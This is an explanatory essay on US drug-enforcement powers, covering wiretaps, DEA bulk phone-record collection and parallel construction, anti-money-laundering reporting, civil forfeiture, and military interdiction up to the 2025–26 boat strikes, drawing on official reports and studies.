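Listening to private calls is the most tightly regulated of these methods. A judge must authorise each wiretap, for 30 days at a time. In 2025 the average wiretap ran for 47 days and cost $92,963, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Drugs remain the most common reason for a wiretap. The 2024 figures come from the U.S. Courts, the 2004 figures from their *2004 Wiretap Report*, and the 2012 figures from Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site that quotes that year's official report.

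| Year | Wiretap applications with drugs as the most serious offence | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,308 | 76% |
| 2012 | 2,967 | 87% |
| 2015 | 3,292 | 79% |
| 2024 | 1,115 | 49% |
| 2025 | 887 | 51% |

The drug share of wiretap applications may have fallen after 2015 partly because of how cases were classified. In 2025, 51 per cent of applications were classified as drug cases and another 32 per cent as "other" offences, some of which also involved drugs, so the true drug share was between 51 and 83 per cent. Even if all the "other" cases involved drugs, the number of drug wiretaps would still have fallen by more than half since 2015, so police clearly use this power less in drug enforcement than they did.

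The decline does not necessarily mean that police are leaving suspects alone. Officers met encryption in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and failed to break it in 486 of them, which makes tapping less attractive. According to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), the official count also excludes taps under the foreign intelligence law, and courts need not report interceptions to which one party consents, such as an informant's recordings of a dealer.

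### The DEA's record of international calls

Drug investigators did not need a judge's approval to get records of who called whom, because the drug law of 1970 lets the DEA issue its own subpoenas for any records "relevant or material" to a drug investigation. Agents normally use this power to request a particular suspect's records, but for about twenty years the DEA also used it to collect records of billions of calls by people it did not suspect of anything. The fullest account is *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Justice (DOJ).

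Attorney General William Barr approved the programme after a briefing in January 1992. The DEA served its first subpoenas on telephone companies the following year, and the collection expanded from calls to one country to calls to scores of countries. Companies had to hand over records of all calls on their networks from the United States to any country the DEA had linked to drugs. Some companies also supplied records of calls between two foreign countries that passed through their networks. Each record gave the two telephone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not its content or the callers' names. The DEA deleted records after two years.

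An investigator who wanted to use the collection submitted a telephone number and explained its connection to an active case. A DEA coordinator checked whether the explanation amounted to reasonable suspicion. One official told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he would reject a request that said only "number from pocket trash", without saying whose pocket it was or how the number related to the case. If the coordinator approved, analysts looked up the number's calls and compared them with other investigations, which could reveal that two dealers in different cities had the same supplier abroad. The DEA considered this essential for mapping international trafficking groups, although the papers the Inspector General examined did not measure its value.

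The safeguards depended on the DEA to supervise itself. The agency told Congress in 2007 that it kept detailed records of all requests for audit purposes, but it never carried out an audit. It paid the telephone companies for their cooperation and did not plan to take a company to court for refusing, so no judge was likely to examine the subpoenas. Only four members of Congress received briefings in 1996 and 1997, and none did in the next ten years.

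In 1999 the FBI's general counsel called the DEA's bulk collection of telephone records "legally defensible" but thought its legal basis was uncertain. The head of the DEA ordered a memorandum to counter that opinion. In 2005 lawyers in the Justice Department's Criminal Division warned against a similar plan to collect records in bulk, because a court or Congress might react by restricting the DEA's subpoena power. The DEA obtained the information for that plan by other means but continued to collect telephone records.

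The collection stopped on 5 August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' call records to look for terrorists. The DEA asked for permission to resume, then withdrew the request a year later. It switched to a system in which telephone companies keep the records and search them for numbers connected to particular cases. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's programme was illegal under a law worded similarly to the DEA's subpoena statute. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought that most of the court's reasoning would also apply to the DEA, and noted that the NSA had at least needed a court's approval for its searches. But it did not conclude that the DEA had broken the law, because other judges had accepted the government's arguments.

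The DEA used the same power from 2008 to 2013 to collect the names and addresses of everyone who bought a certain product from selected sellers. The official report does not name the product, but The New York Times identified it as money-counting machines. An official who looked through the data in 2010 or early 2011 found purchases by credit unions, churches and colleges. FBI agents refused to take part because the DEA had no particular suspects. The DEA collected records of tens of thousands of purchases but could report at most 131 arrests, a total that included results from another operation. It had no plan to delete the other records, which its rules allowed it to keep for at least 25 more years.

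### Hemisphere and the concealment of evidence

In a third programme, Hemisphere, a telephone company kept call records and sold searches of them. The company, which press reports identified as AT&T, developed the service on its own initiative, and police first used it in 2007 with funding from the White House drug policy office. In March 2025 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General released a new version of its review with much more detail about Hemisphere. The company could search more than 15 years of long-distance and international call records, including calls by customers of other companies. It answered within 48 hours, while an ordinary request to another carrier took one to three months.

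Each Hemisphere subpoena named a particular target, so police did not receive everyone's records, but it gave them access to much more data than they could easily have assembled themselves. Some results also showed the city, state or country from which a mobile telephone had called. From 2011 the FBI declined to receive this location information because Justice Department lawyers doubted that a subpoena was enough to obtain it. The DEA continued to accept it, and had not completed even a draft of a thorough legal analysis of the programme until 2013.

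To keep the call-record programmes secret, the DEA told agents not to mention them in court papers. Agents were to obtain the same evidence again by another route, a practice the DEA calls parallel construction. For example, if a Hemisphere search connected a suspect to a new number, an agent could use an ordinary subpoena to get that number's records from its telephone company and present only those records in court.

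The Inspector General saw nothing inherently wrong with parallel construction, and compared it to confirming a confidential tip. But prosecutors must give defendants certain evidence, and they can't judge what to disclose if agents hide the source from them. DEA training materials prohibited sharing results from the agency's own call-record programme with prosecutors. The DEA denied using parallel construction to evade its duties, and the Inspector General did not test that claim. A defendant who does not know about a search cannot ask a judge to rule on it, which helps explain why the bulk collection lasted for two decades without a court decision on its legality.

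### Which powers spread beyond drugs

The Supreme Court's rules on tips, traffic stops and car searches apply to every kind of crime. Investigators also searched the DEA's telephone records in terrorism cases and in the case of a man accused of breaking the trade embargo against Iran, even though the DEA had promised the companies in its subpoenas that only drug investigators would use the records. The DEA could not say how often it had allowed such searches, and it found no document that explained why they were legal. Other agencies used the purchase records to investigate people-smuggling, benefit fraud, counterfeit goods and illegal gun sales.

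Some of these powers would probably have developed without a drug war. The Supreme Court's view that people have little claim to privacy in the records companies hold about them comes from cases about an illegal whiskey still (1976) and a robbery (1979). The NSA wanted everyone's call records because of terrorism, although the DEA had begun collecting them eight years before the attacks of September 2001. Los Angeles formed the first well-known SWAT team in the 1960s to deal with snipers and riots. Railways would have had reason to test their crews after crashes even if alcohol had been the only problem.

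Drug prohibition explains how often police use raids and wiretaps better than it explains why they have those powers. SWAT teams would have existed anyway, but without drug searches most of them would have had little to do. Congress regulated wiretapping in 1968 with organised crime in mind, yet by 2012 drugs accounted for nearly nine in ten wiretap applications. Drug sales are far more common than kidnappings or sieges, and they seldom have a witness who will come forward. A ban that creates a large illegal market therefore gives police constant occasions to use powers they might otherwise have kept for emergencies.

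## Tracking and seizing money

Drug sellers must store, move or spend the money they make, which is often in cash. Governments pursue that money by requiring banks to report on their customers, and through civil forfeiture, which lets police take property they link to a crime even if the owner is never convicted. Both powers predate Nixon's war on drugs, but Congress greatly strengthened them in the 1980s for use against traffickers.

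### How banks came to report on their customers

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 with little thought of drugs. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), the hearings dealt with insider trading, organised crime and the secret foreign accounts of powerful people. The Act limits bank secrecy by requiring banks to keep records of accounts and transactions, and to report any cash transaction above $10,000. Congress has never raised that threshold, although $10,000 in 1970 was worth at least $80,000 in today's money, so inflation alone has brought many more people under the rule. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, and ruled in a 1976 case involving a whiskey still that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records.

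Drugs became the main concern in the 1980s. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made it a federal crime to launder money, which means handling the proceeds of crime to hide their source. It also banned structuring, which means splitting a large sum into smaller ones to avoid a report. A café owner who deposits $9,500 on each of three days for that purpose commits a crime, even if all the money came from legal sales.

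The 1988 drug convention spread the laundering offence to other countries. It requires states to punish people who transfer or disguise property they know to be the proceeds of drug trafficking, and it lets courts infer that knowledge from the circumstances. States must also be able to confiscate the proceeds. They may consider making owners prove that suspect property has a lawful source, but the treaty does not require this.

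A rule that covered only drug money proved easy to evade, because a banker could claim to have thought the cash came from some other crime. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) describes how the Council of Europe addressed this with a 1990 convention that reached beyond drugs. At a UN conference in 1994, China and Russia still wanted to restrict the controls to drug money, but the rules have since spread to the proceeds of all crimes, including tax evasion abroad. Officials broadened the rules to close a gap, as they did when they extended drug bans to new chemicals.

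The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989 with the drug trade in mind, sets the international standards against money laundering. It issued its first 40 recommendations in April 1990, according to RUSI's *Deep Impact?*. Unlike the International Narcotics Control Board, whose strongest sanction is an embargo on the licensed drug trade, FATF can affect almost every payment a country makes abroad. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Dealing with foreign banks then becomes slower and more expensive for those countries, or the banks refuse their business.

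After the attacks of September 2001, governments used the same system against the financing of terrorism. American banks had long resisted a duty to investigate who their customers were, which some proposals for a computing ban would extend to chip sellers. Judge and Kashyap report that after the attacks this duty became law without meaningful resistance, and they call the history of the American rules a "largely one-way ratchet". Drugs drove much of the expansion between 1986 and 1994, but the rules would probably have grown after 2001 even if the drug trade had disappeared.

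### What a bank reports

A cash report is automatic, while a suspicious-activity report depends on the bank's judgement. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that collects both kinds, sets out when a bank must file one. The transactions must add up to at least $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect one of these things:

- they involve laundering or another crime;
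- the customer has designed them to evade the reporting rules;
- they have no apparent lawful purpose, or do not fit what this customer normally does, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The café owner's three deposits would probably lead the bank to file a suspicious-activity report, even though they would not trigger a cash report. The bank describes what it saw and sends the report to FinCEN. It is not allowed to tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued over the report. Investigators can then find the report by searching for a name, an address or an account number, without asking a judge.

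Banks and other firms filed 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2025 and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, about 13,000 a day. Judge and Kashyap put the number of suspicious-activity reports in 1996 at just over 60,000. Part of the increase came from requiring businesses other than banks to report, and part may reflect more fraud and better software. But banks also have good reason to report too much, because they risk a heavy fine if they miss a launderer and lose little by reporting an innocent customer.

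Officials searched the collection more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. FinCEN says that 47.6 per cent of active investigations in the FBI's programme against organised drug crime had links to one of these reports. With 26 million new reports a year, however, many suspects will appear in one whether or not it helps solve the case. The tax agency's criminal investigators searched the data in 94 per cent of their cases, but only 11.7 per cent of the investigations they opened began with a report. The system seems to help investigators follow people they already suspect more often than it helps them find new suspects.

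### How much criminal money governments recover

The best-known estimate of what these rules achieve is from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concludes that they have an impact of less than 0.1 per cent on criminal finances and cost businesses over a hundred times what governments recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: governments recover about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion in criminal income, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion. Judge and Kashyap cite other estimates of 0.2 per cent, from UNODC, and 1.1 per cent, from Europol.

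Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and the findings cannot be definitive. The estimate of total criminal income is the weakest. Levi describes the circulating global figures as "facts by repetition", and no agency judges its own work against them. The cost of laundering checks is also uncertain, because banks run them through the same departments as fraud and sanctions checks, and a survey cannot easily separate the three.

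Better data probably wouldn't change the conclusion that governments recover very little. If criminals made $1 trillion a year instead of $3 trillion, the $3 billion recovered would still be only 0.3 per cent of the total. It would be a tenth only if criminals worldwide earned $30 billion, far less than Americans alone spend on illegal drugs.

Judge and Kashyap point out that low recoveries don't prove the rules fail to reduce crime, since a system that scared criminals away would also leave little money to find. They think that without the rules, police and prosecutors would find criminals harder and more expensive to catch. If the rules also made laundering much more dangerous, launderers should charge more, as street dealers do for the risk of prison. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter find no evidence that laundering has become harder or less common, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are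 Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

A bank can also meet the rules formally while doing little to detect laundering. The Regulatory Review notes that TD Bank's anti-money-laundering programme had remained adequate on paper. Yet the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years, and criminal groups moved hundreds of millions of dollars through it. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money.

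Anti-laundering rules harm some people who have done nothing wrong. Banks close the accounts of customers who look risky, including charities and firms in poor countries, because checking them costs more than their business is worth. The rules also increased the punishment of minor offenders. Judge and Kashyap cite work by Tino Cuéllar showing that American prosecutors in the 1990s often added laundering charges to low-level drug cases, which led to substantially longer sentences.

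In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to loosen the rules. Banks would have more freedom to concentrate on the customers they consider risky, and regulators would act only against serious or systemic failures, after consulting FinCEN. Banks would still have to report on their customers.

### How civil forfeiture works

In a criminal forfeiture, a prosecutor convicts a person and then shows that the person's property is connected to the crime. In a civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, so American cases have names like United States v. $8,040 United States Currency. The idea comes from customs and piracy law, which let courts take a ship when its owner lived abroad and could not be tried.

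In October 2020, police searched the flat of Cristal Starling, who ran a food cart in Rochester, New York, and was saving for a truck. They believed that her boyfriend, who was staying there, sold drugs. They found nothing illegal but took her savings of $8,040 as his suspected drug proceeds. The case opens the latest edition of *Policing for Profit*, published in March 2026 by the Institute for Justice. The institute is a law firm that campaigns and litigates against civil forfeiture, and it represented Starling, so it did not choose the example at random.

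Federal law, mainly the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, sets out what happens next.

1. *Seizure.* Officers need probable cause to link the property to a crime. They need not arrest or charge anyone.
2. *Notice.* The agency normally has 60 days to write to the owner. When local police have handed the property to a federal agency, it has 90.
3. *Claim.* The owner has about 35 days to file a sworn claim. If nobody files one, the agency usually keeps the property by administrative forfeiture, without any judge. Real estate must always go to court.
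4. *Lawsuit.* After a claim, the government has 90 days to sue or return the property. The owner must then file another claim, this time with the court, and answer the government's complaint.
5. *Hearing.* The government must show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime. Owners who say that someone else misused their property must prove their own innocence.

Besides filing a claim, owners can petition the agency for mercy, which in effect concedes that the agency may keep the property, or ask for the property back during the case on grounds of hardship. By the Institute for Justice's count, the deadlines before a hearing add up to 326 days, and the hearing has no deadline.

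Starling filed the first claim without a lawyer and did not realise she needed to file the second. The court gave the money to the government by default, although a jury had already acquitted her boyfriend. A federal appeals court revived her claim in 2023.

Agencies keep money they seize. Congress let federal agencies keep all their forfeiture proceeds in the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 to encourage drug enforcement. The same law created equitable sharing, under which state and local police hand seized property to a federal agency and receive up to 80 per cent of its value. According to the Institute for Justice, Rochester's police could have collected as much as $6,432 of Starling's savings.

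Equitable sharing also weakens state reforms. Where state law requires a conviction for forfeiture, or sends the proceeds to the general budget, police can use federal forfeiture instead and still receive a share of the proceeds. Eleven states and the District of Columbia have tried to limit this, according to the Institute for Justice's *Civil Forfeiture Legislative Highlights*.

### Why owners give up

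Starling lost more than most owners do. In the 24 states with data, half of all cash forfeitures are worth less than $1,678, and the institute estimates that a lawyer for a simple case costs $3,300. Suppose police find $1,678 in a driver's car at a traffic stop and take it as suspected drug money. The driver's choices look like this:

| Choice | Money returned | Legal cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
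| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Settle for half, without a lawyer | $839 | $0 | +$839 |
| Hire a lawyer and win | $1,678 | $3,300 | −$1,622 |
| Hire a lawyer and lose | $0 | $3,300 | −$3,300 |

Hiring a lawyer would leave the driver worse off even if the driver were certain to win. An owner with an even chance of winning can expect to gain from hiring one only if the police have taken more than $6,600. Some laws make the government pay the legal costs of owners who win, but the owner must first find a lawyer willing to risk going unpaid if the case is lost. Seven states provide a lawyer in at least some forfeiture cases, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Report highlights major flaws of state civil forfeiture laws* (2026).

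Federal seizures are larger, with a median of $13,695 in Justice Department cash cases from 2019 to 2023, so more owners have enough at stake to contest them. Even so, the department completed 71 per cent of its revenue-generating forfeitures administratively. The Institute for Justice's *Civil Forfeiture Keeps Raking in Billions of Dollars* (2026) reports that in three states with data, owners lost between 62 and 76 per cent of cases by default.

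Official records can understate how often owners contest forfeitures. In Indiana's reports, owners contest 0.2 per cent of forfeitures, but the Institute for Justice examined a sample of court cases for *Indiana's Poor Forfeiture Reporting Masks Weak Forfeiture Cases* (2025) and found that owners contested more than a third. Most of the contested cases ended in a settlement that returned at least half of the property's value. Judges decided only 18 cases, or 4 per cent of the sample.

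Both guilty and innocent owners may let a forfeiture go through by default. A drug courier has good reason to abandon the money, because a sworn claim to it could become evidence in a criminal trial. An innocent owner may well abandon it too when a lawyer costs twice what police took, so the default rate cannot show how many owners of either kind there are. Conviction records cannot show this either. According to the Institute for Justice's *There Is Little Evidence Forfeiture Targets Criminals*, an average of 53 per cent of forfeitures in eight states with consistent data came with somebody's conviction, though not necessarily the owner's. The owners in the remaining cases would include innocent people as well as dealers whom prosecutors could not convict or did not try to.

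### How much money police take

The institute counts at least $82 billion in forfeitures since 2000, of which federal agencies took more than $57 billion. In 2023 the federal total was $4.5 billion, and 45 states together collected nearly $300 million.

These totals overstate what civil forfeiture takes from people like Starling, because they include criminal forfeitures and a few very large cases. Deposits in the Treasury's forfeiture fund rose from $737 million in 2014 to $4.6 billion in 2015, then fell to $773 million. In most recent years the federal total has been between $2 billion and $3 billion, up considerably from $611 million in 2000 even after inflation. The state figures, however, are probably too low, because many agencies keep poor records.

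Hundreds of federal statutes now authorise forfeiture, many of them for offences unrelated to the drug trade.

### Whether the money changes what police do

An agency that keeps what it seizes may put finding cash ahead of finding drugs. In *Police Bureaucracies, Their Incentives, and the War on Drugs*, Benson, Rasmussen and Sollars (1995) argued that the 1984 law helps explain why local police put so much more effort into drug enforcement over the next five years. They found that seizures increased the money police agencies had to spend, so local governments had not fully offset the seizures by cutting police budgets.

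*Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007) found that when police seized more, counties took back part of the gain by giving them less from other funds. Police responded to what was left after these cuts, not to the share the law promised them. This is better evidence that money influences policing than a rise in seizures after 1984 would be, because cocaine was also spreading then. It also suggests that the effect is smaller than the law's generous terms would imply.

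Most departments receive modest sums. Since 2000 the federal government has passed more than $10.3 billion to state and local agencies, or about $430 million a year. If the roughly 5,400 agencies now in the scheme shared that equally, each would get about $80,000 a year, which might pay for one officer. An incentive this small probably explains little of the nationwide growth in drug enforcement.

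Forfeiture revenue can matter a great deal in a small place with a busy road. Logan County, Kansas, has fewer than 3,000 people and about a mile of interstate highway. Its sheriff's office reported forfeiting over a million dollars between 2019 and 2023. Of its 28 forfeitures, 27 came from warrantless searches of out-of-state residents on that mile of road. The Supreme Court's rules on traffic stops make such searches easy to begin, and owners who live far away are less likely to return to contest a forfeiture. The institute chose Logan County because its revenue was so high, so the county is an example of what the incentive can do rather than of typical practice.

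### The case for forfeiture, and New Mexico's experiment

Police and prosecutors argue that forfeiture takes the profit out of crime and gives them resources to fight it (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Federal Loophole Thwarts State Curbs on Police Seizures of Property*, 2021). A trafficker facing a few years in prison may still come out rich if the state can't seize the money. Civil cases also reach property that criminal courts cannot, such as the assets of a trafficker who has died or fled abroad, or cash carried by a courier who denies owning it.

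The Justice Department, through then deputy attorney general Rod Rosenstein, has also defended forfeiture as a way to compensate victims of crime. Criminal Legal News' *Police Say Seizing Property Without Trial Helps Keep Crime Down* cites the institute's finding that less than a third of the department's forfeiture income goes to victims and other third parties. The compensation argument is strong in fraud cases, where the money belonged to somebody else, but weaker for drug money, which buyers handed over willingly.

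If forfeiture deters traffickers or pays for better policing, places that collect more from it should have less drug use or solve more crimes. The economist Brian Kelly tested this in Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota in a study published by the Institute for Justice. He found no statistically significant relationship between forfeiture and either outcome, according to Reason's *Civil Forfeiture Does Not Seem To Reduce Drug Use*. Such comparisons can miss a real benefit, because a worsening drug trade would raise both seizures and drug use.

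New Mexico offers a cleaner test. In 2015 it abolished civil forfeiture, kept criminal forfeiture, and sent all the proceeds to the state's general fund. The chair of the state's sheriffs' association predicted that cartels would increase their laundering and cash dealings there "tenfold", according to the Institute for Justice (2024). Three of the institute's researchers compared nine years of monthly FBI data from New Mexico with data from Colorado and Texas. Relative to those states, New Mexico had no significant change in crime, arrests or the number of police. The results appeared in the peer-reviewed *Criminal Justice Review*, and the institute's *New Mexico Ended Civil Forfeiture* (2024) summarises them.

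The study measured ordinary crimes such as burglary and assault, so it does not show whether the sheriff was right about laundering. Local governments may have replaced the lost revenue, in which case police lost little money and any effect on crime would have been hard to detect. Albuquerque, the state's largest city, also kept seizing drivers' cars under its own ordinance until 2018. But opponents of the reform had predicted obvious harm, and a large rise in crime should have been visible within three years, even with the ban only partly enforced.

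### Courts and legislatures since 2019

The Supreme Court has recently considered forfeiture twice. In Timbs v. Indiana (2019), the state tried to take a Land Rover worth about $42,000 from a man who had sold a small amount of heroin, an offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. The justices ruled unanimously that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to the states, but they did not say how much is excessive. The Tenth Amendment Center quotes a forecast that the ruling might matter little if courts applied it only to extreme cases. The ruling offers little help to someone whose $1,678 has been seized, since a sum that small will rarely look excessive once a court has accepted that it came from drugs.

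Culley v. Marshall (2024) concerned two women in Alabama who had lent their cars to people whom police then arrested on drug charges. The state kept the cars for more than a year. The owners wanted an early hearing on whether the police could hold the cars while the forfeiture case went on. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution guarantees a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate earlier one. The institute correctly presents the decision as reaffirming owners' right to a hearing, but the two women lost. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but questioned whether modern forfeiture is compatible with due process, and Justice Clarence Thomas joined his opinion.

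The executive branch has ended the practice of DEA officers approaching travellers at airports and stations, asking to search their bags and seizing the cash they found. In November 2024, after criticism from the Justice Department's Inspector General, the deputy attorney general suspended such searches unless they were part of an existing investigation, and the DEA closed the programme in January 2025. Between 2022 and 2024, officers in the programme seized $22 million in cash and made 57 arrests, or about $386,000 seized per arrest. By comparison, the DEA's investigations of particular criminal networks led to thousands of arrests.

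Congress has not followed. The FAIR Act would have ended administrative forfeiture and sent forfeiture proceeds to the Treasury's general fund. The House Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in 2023, but it did not become law. In March 2026 the institute reported that reform efforts had stalled in the past few years.

States have done more. The Institute for Justice counts four that have replaced civil forfeiture with criminal forfeiture. *Most Civil Forfeiture Victims Never See the Inside of a Courtroom* (Tuccille, 2026) reports that fifteen states require a conviction before forfeiture, though many of those laws have loopholes. The Institute for Justice's *Recent Reforms and Overall Grades* finds that state and federal lawmakers passed 47 forfeiture reforms between 2015 and 2020, but fewer than half as many in the next five years. Some of the later laws protect small sums. Delaware,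 for example, barred police from seizing less than $500 in cash and gave owners a right to legal fees. Since 2020 no state has reduced the share of the proceeds that its police may keep.

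## Military force against the drug trade

The US military first helped police enforce drug laws by lending them equipment, and later by tracking smugglers' ships and aircraft. For decades, when US authorities caught a drug boat at sea, they arrested the crew and kept the cargo as evidence. Since September 2025, the military has destroyed such boats from the air, killing nearly everyone aboard.

### From lending equipment to tracking smugglers

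The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits when American troops can enforce civilian law. *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics* (Lewis, 2026) explains that the Coast Guard is an exception because Congress made it both a military service and a police agency. In 1981 Congress loosened the restriction to let the other services share information with police, train them, and lend them equipment and bases, but soldiers still could not search, seize or arrest. The Navy worked within this rule by carrying Coast Guard teams, who boarded suspect vessels and made the arrests.

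In April 1986, President Ronald Reagan signed a directive declaring the drug trade a threat to national security. That July, about 160 American soldiers with six helicopters went to Bolivia to fly local police to cocaine laboratories. The price of coca leaf collapsed while the laboratories' owners were in hiding, then recovered after the Americans left.

Many members of Congress wanted the military to do more, but Pentagon leaders resisted. In 1988, Peter Reuter and two colleagues finished a RAND Corporation study that the Pentagon had commissioned. They estimated that even a large increase in military interdiction would probably cut American cocaine consumption by no more than 5 per cent. Congress expanded the military's role anyway, and from 1989 the Defense Department had the lead role in detecting drug shipments by air and sea. The Pentagon's reluctance counts against the idea that agencies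 always push for a bigger drug war, although its leaders became more willing to take on the mission as the Cold War ended.

The limits on soldiers sometimes tightened again. In May 1997 a Marine on a hidden anti-drug patrol near the Mexican border shot and killed Esequiel Hernández, an 18-year-old American who was herding goats and had no connection to drugs. The Pentagon then suspended such patrols.

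### Surplus equipment for police

In 1990 Congress also let the Pentagon give surplus equipment to police, but only for drug enforcement. In 1996 it opened the scheme, now known as the 1033 programme, to all police work, with preference for drug and terrorism cases. Departments pay for shipping and upkeep. They receive plenty of ordinary office and camping gear, but also rifles and armoured vehicles.

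Two economic studies published in 2017 found that this equipment reduced crime, and the Trump administration cited such research that August when it lifted President Barack Obama's limits on the equipment. But Anna Gunderson and five colleagues (2021) showed that the earlier studies had relied on faulty county-level records. With better data on individual police agencies, they found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

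Kenneth Lowande (2021) examined 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that the older data had missed most of the changes in what departments held. Lowande then studied the effects of Obama's limits, which had forced several hundred departments to return certain items, including tracked armoured vehicles. Those departments had no detectable rise in violent crime or in danger to officers compared with departments that kept similar equipment. The recall covered only some kinds of equipment, so it cannot show what would happen if police gave up all of it. But the result is consistent with Mummolo's finding that acquiring a SWAT team brought no detectable benefit.

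### Plan Colombia

The largest American effort to use soldiers against drugs abroad worked through the Colombian army. In 1999 Colombia announced a plan to halve drug production within six years and to retake territory from guerrillas and paramilitaries funded largely by the trade. By 2008 the United States had provided more than $6 billion. Nearly $4.9 billion of that went to the Colombian military and police for helicopters, training and aerial spraying of coca fields.

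*Plan Colombia* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, compared the results with both goals. Heroin production fell by about half between 2000 and 2006. Cocaine production rose by about 4 per cent, from 530 to 550 metric tons, and coca planting rose by 15 per cent. Some of the increase in planting may reflect only a wider search, since analysts surveyed 23.6 million hectares in 2006, up from 10.9 million in 2004.

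Colombia produced 535 tons of cocaine in 2007, nearly the same as in 2000, before most of the aid arrived. Producers in Peru and Bolivia had also expanded, so South American output was 12 per cent higher in 2007 than in 2000. The White House drug policy office preferred to measure from 2001, when Colombian output peaked at 700 tons, which gave a fall of almost 25 per cent by 2007.

The plan did much better on security. Murders and kidnappings fell by at least a third between 2000 and 2007, according to Colombian figures. The FARC, the largest guerrilla group, shrank from about 17,000 members to 8,000 or fewer. But soldiers also killed civilians and presented them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombia's peace tribunal has counted at least 6,402 such killings between 2002 and 2008.

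An army could drive guerrillas out of a district, but farmers could replant coca somewhere more remote. In a later review, GAO found that the US government still lacked the information to choose the most effective combination of destroying crops, intercepting drugs and helping farmers grow something else.

### How safeguards decayed in Peru

In the early 1990s, small aircraft carried half-processed coca from Peru to laboratories in Colombia, and American crews helped Peru's air force find the planes. The United States stopped sharing this information in 1994 because government lawyers feared that Americans who helped shoot down civilian aircraft could face prosecution. Congress then protected them from liability if the president certified that the partner country had proper safeguards. Before shooting a plane down, crews had to identify it, warn it by radio and visual signals, and fire warning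 shots.

The programme restarted in 1995 with help from the CIA. On 20 April 2001 a CIA aircraft tracked a floatplane that was following the Amazon in daylight, and a Peruvian jet fired on the floatplane. According to the State Department's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001), the Peruvians had mistaken the floatplane's behaviour for a trafficker's. The floatplane was carrying an American missionary family of four and their pilot. The gunfire killed the mother, Veronica Bowers, and her baby daughter, and seriously wounded the pilot.

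The CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008) contradicts the claim, which CIA officers were making within hours of the attack, that it was a single mistake in a well-run programme. In many cases the Peruvian fighter had shot down its target within two or three minutes of sighting it, without properly identifying it or giving the pilot time to respond to a warning. None of the Peruvian pilots whom investigators interviewed had ever given the visual signals. Truthout reports that the investigation found violations in all 15 shootdowns in which the CIA took part.

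Crews skipped the safeguards because each one took time and gave the target a chance to escape. The CIA Inspector General found that the people who changed the procedures had no authority to do so. Meanwhile, the CIA told Congress that the programme complied with the law. After the missionaries' deaths, the CIA found years of violations in its own reviews but withheld the findings from Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. Its lawyers advised managers to avoid putting findings in writing.

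These failures continued for six years partly because each destroyed plane looked like a success. People killed in a crash could not prove that they had been carrying no drugs, and a missionary family was unusual because no official could plausibly question its innocence. The programme probably did frighten smugglers' pilots, though coca growing shifted to Colombia in those years. The United States ended its part in the Peruvian programme after 2001 and began a similar one in Colombia in 2003 with tighter rules.

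### Strikes on boats since September 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that officials said belonged to a Venezuelan cartel. The first missile left two men clinging to the wreckage, and a further attack killed them. The strike began a campaign, later named Operation Southern Spear, that spread to the eastern Pacific. By 1 December 2026 the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to CNN's count in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

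Another strike killed two people on 5 December. Afterwards, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the total death toll from the strikes at 248 or more, while Drug War Chronicle's *US Kills Two More in Caribbean Boat Strike* gave 251. The higher figure includes 23 people who survived the initial blast but whom rescuers never found.

The pace of strikes has varied, with none between 21 June and 23 August 2026, while the military helped with earthquake relief in Venezuela and reviewed its procedures. The military has since revised its targeting rules, which remain secret.

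The administration took several related steps during this period, though some had little to do with drug boats.

| Date | Step | Connection with the boat strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2025 | The State Department lists eight cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations | The military may attack only groups with a terrorist designation |
| 15 December 2025 | President Donald Trump declares illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction | The order follows more than twenty strikes, mostly on suspected cocaine routes |
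| 3 January 2026 | US forces capture President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas | Strikes continue after the raid |
| August 2026 | News reports describe a Justice Department plan to revive prize courts | None: the plan concerns Iranian oil tankers |

The fentanyl order told officials to consider using a law that permits military help to the Justice Department in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. The order could therefore give the government another way around the limits on using soldiers for police work. Maduro now awaits trial in New York on charges that include drug trafficking. The raid that captured him had a precedent in December 1989, when American troops invaded Panama and brought its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida to face drug charges.

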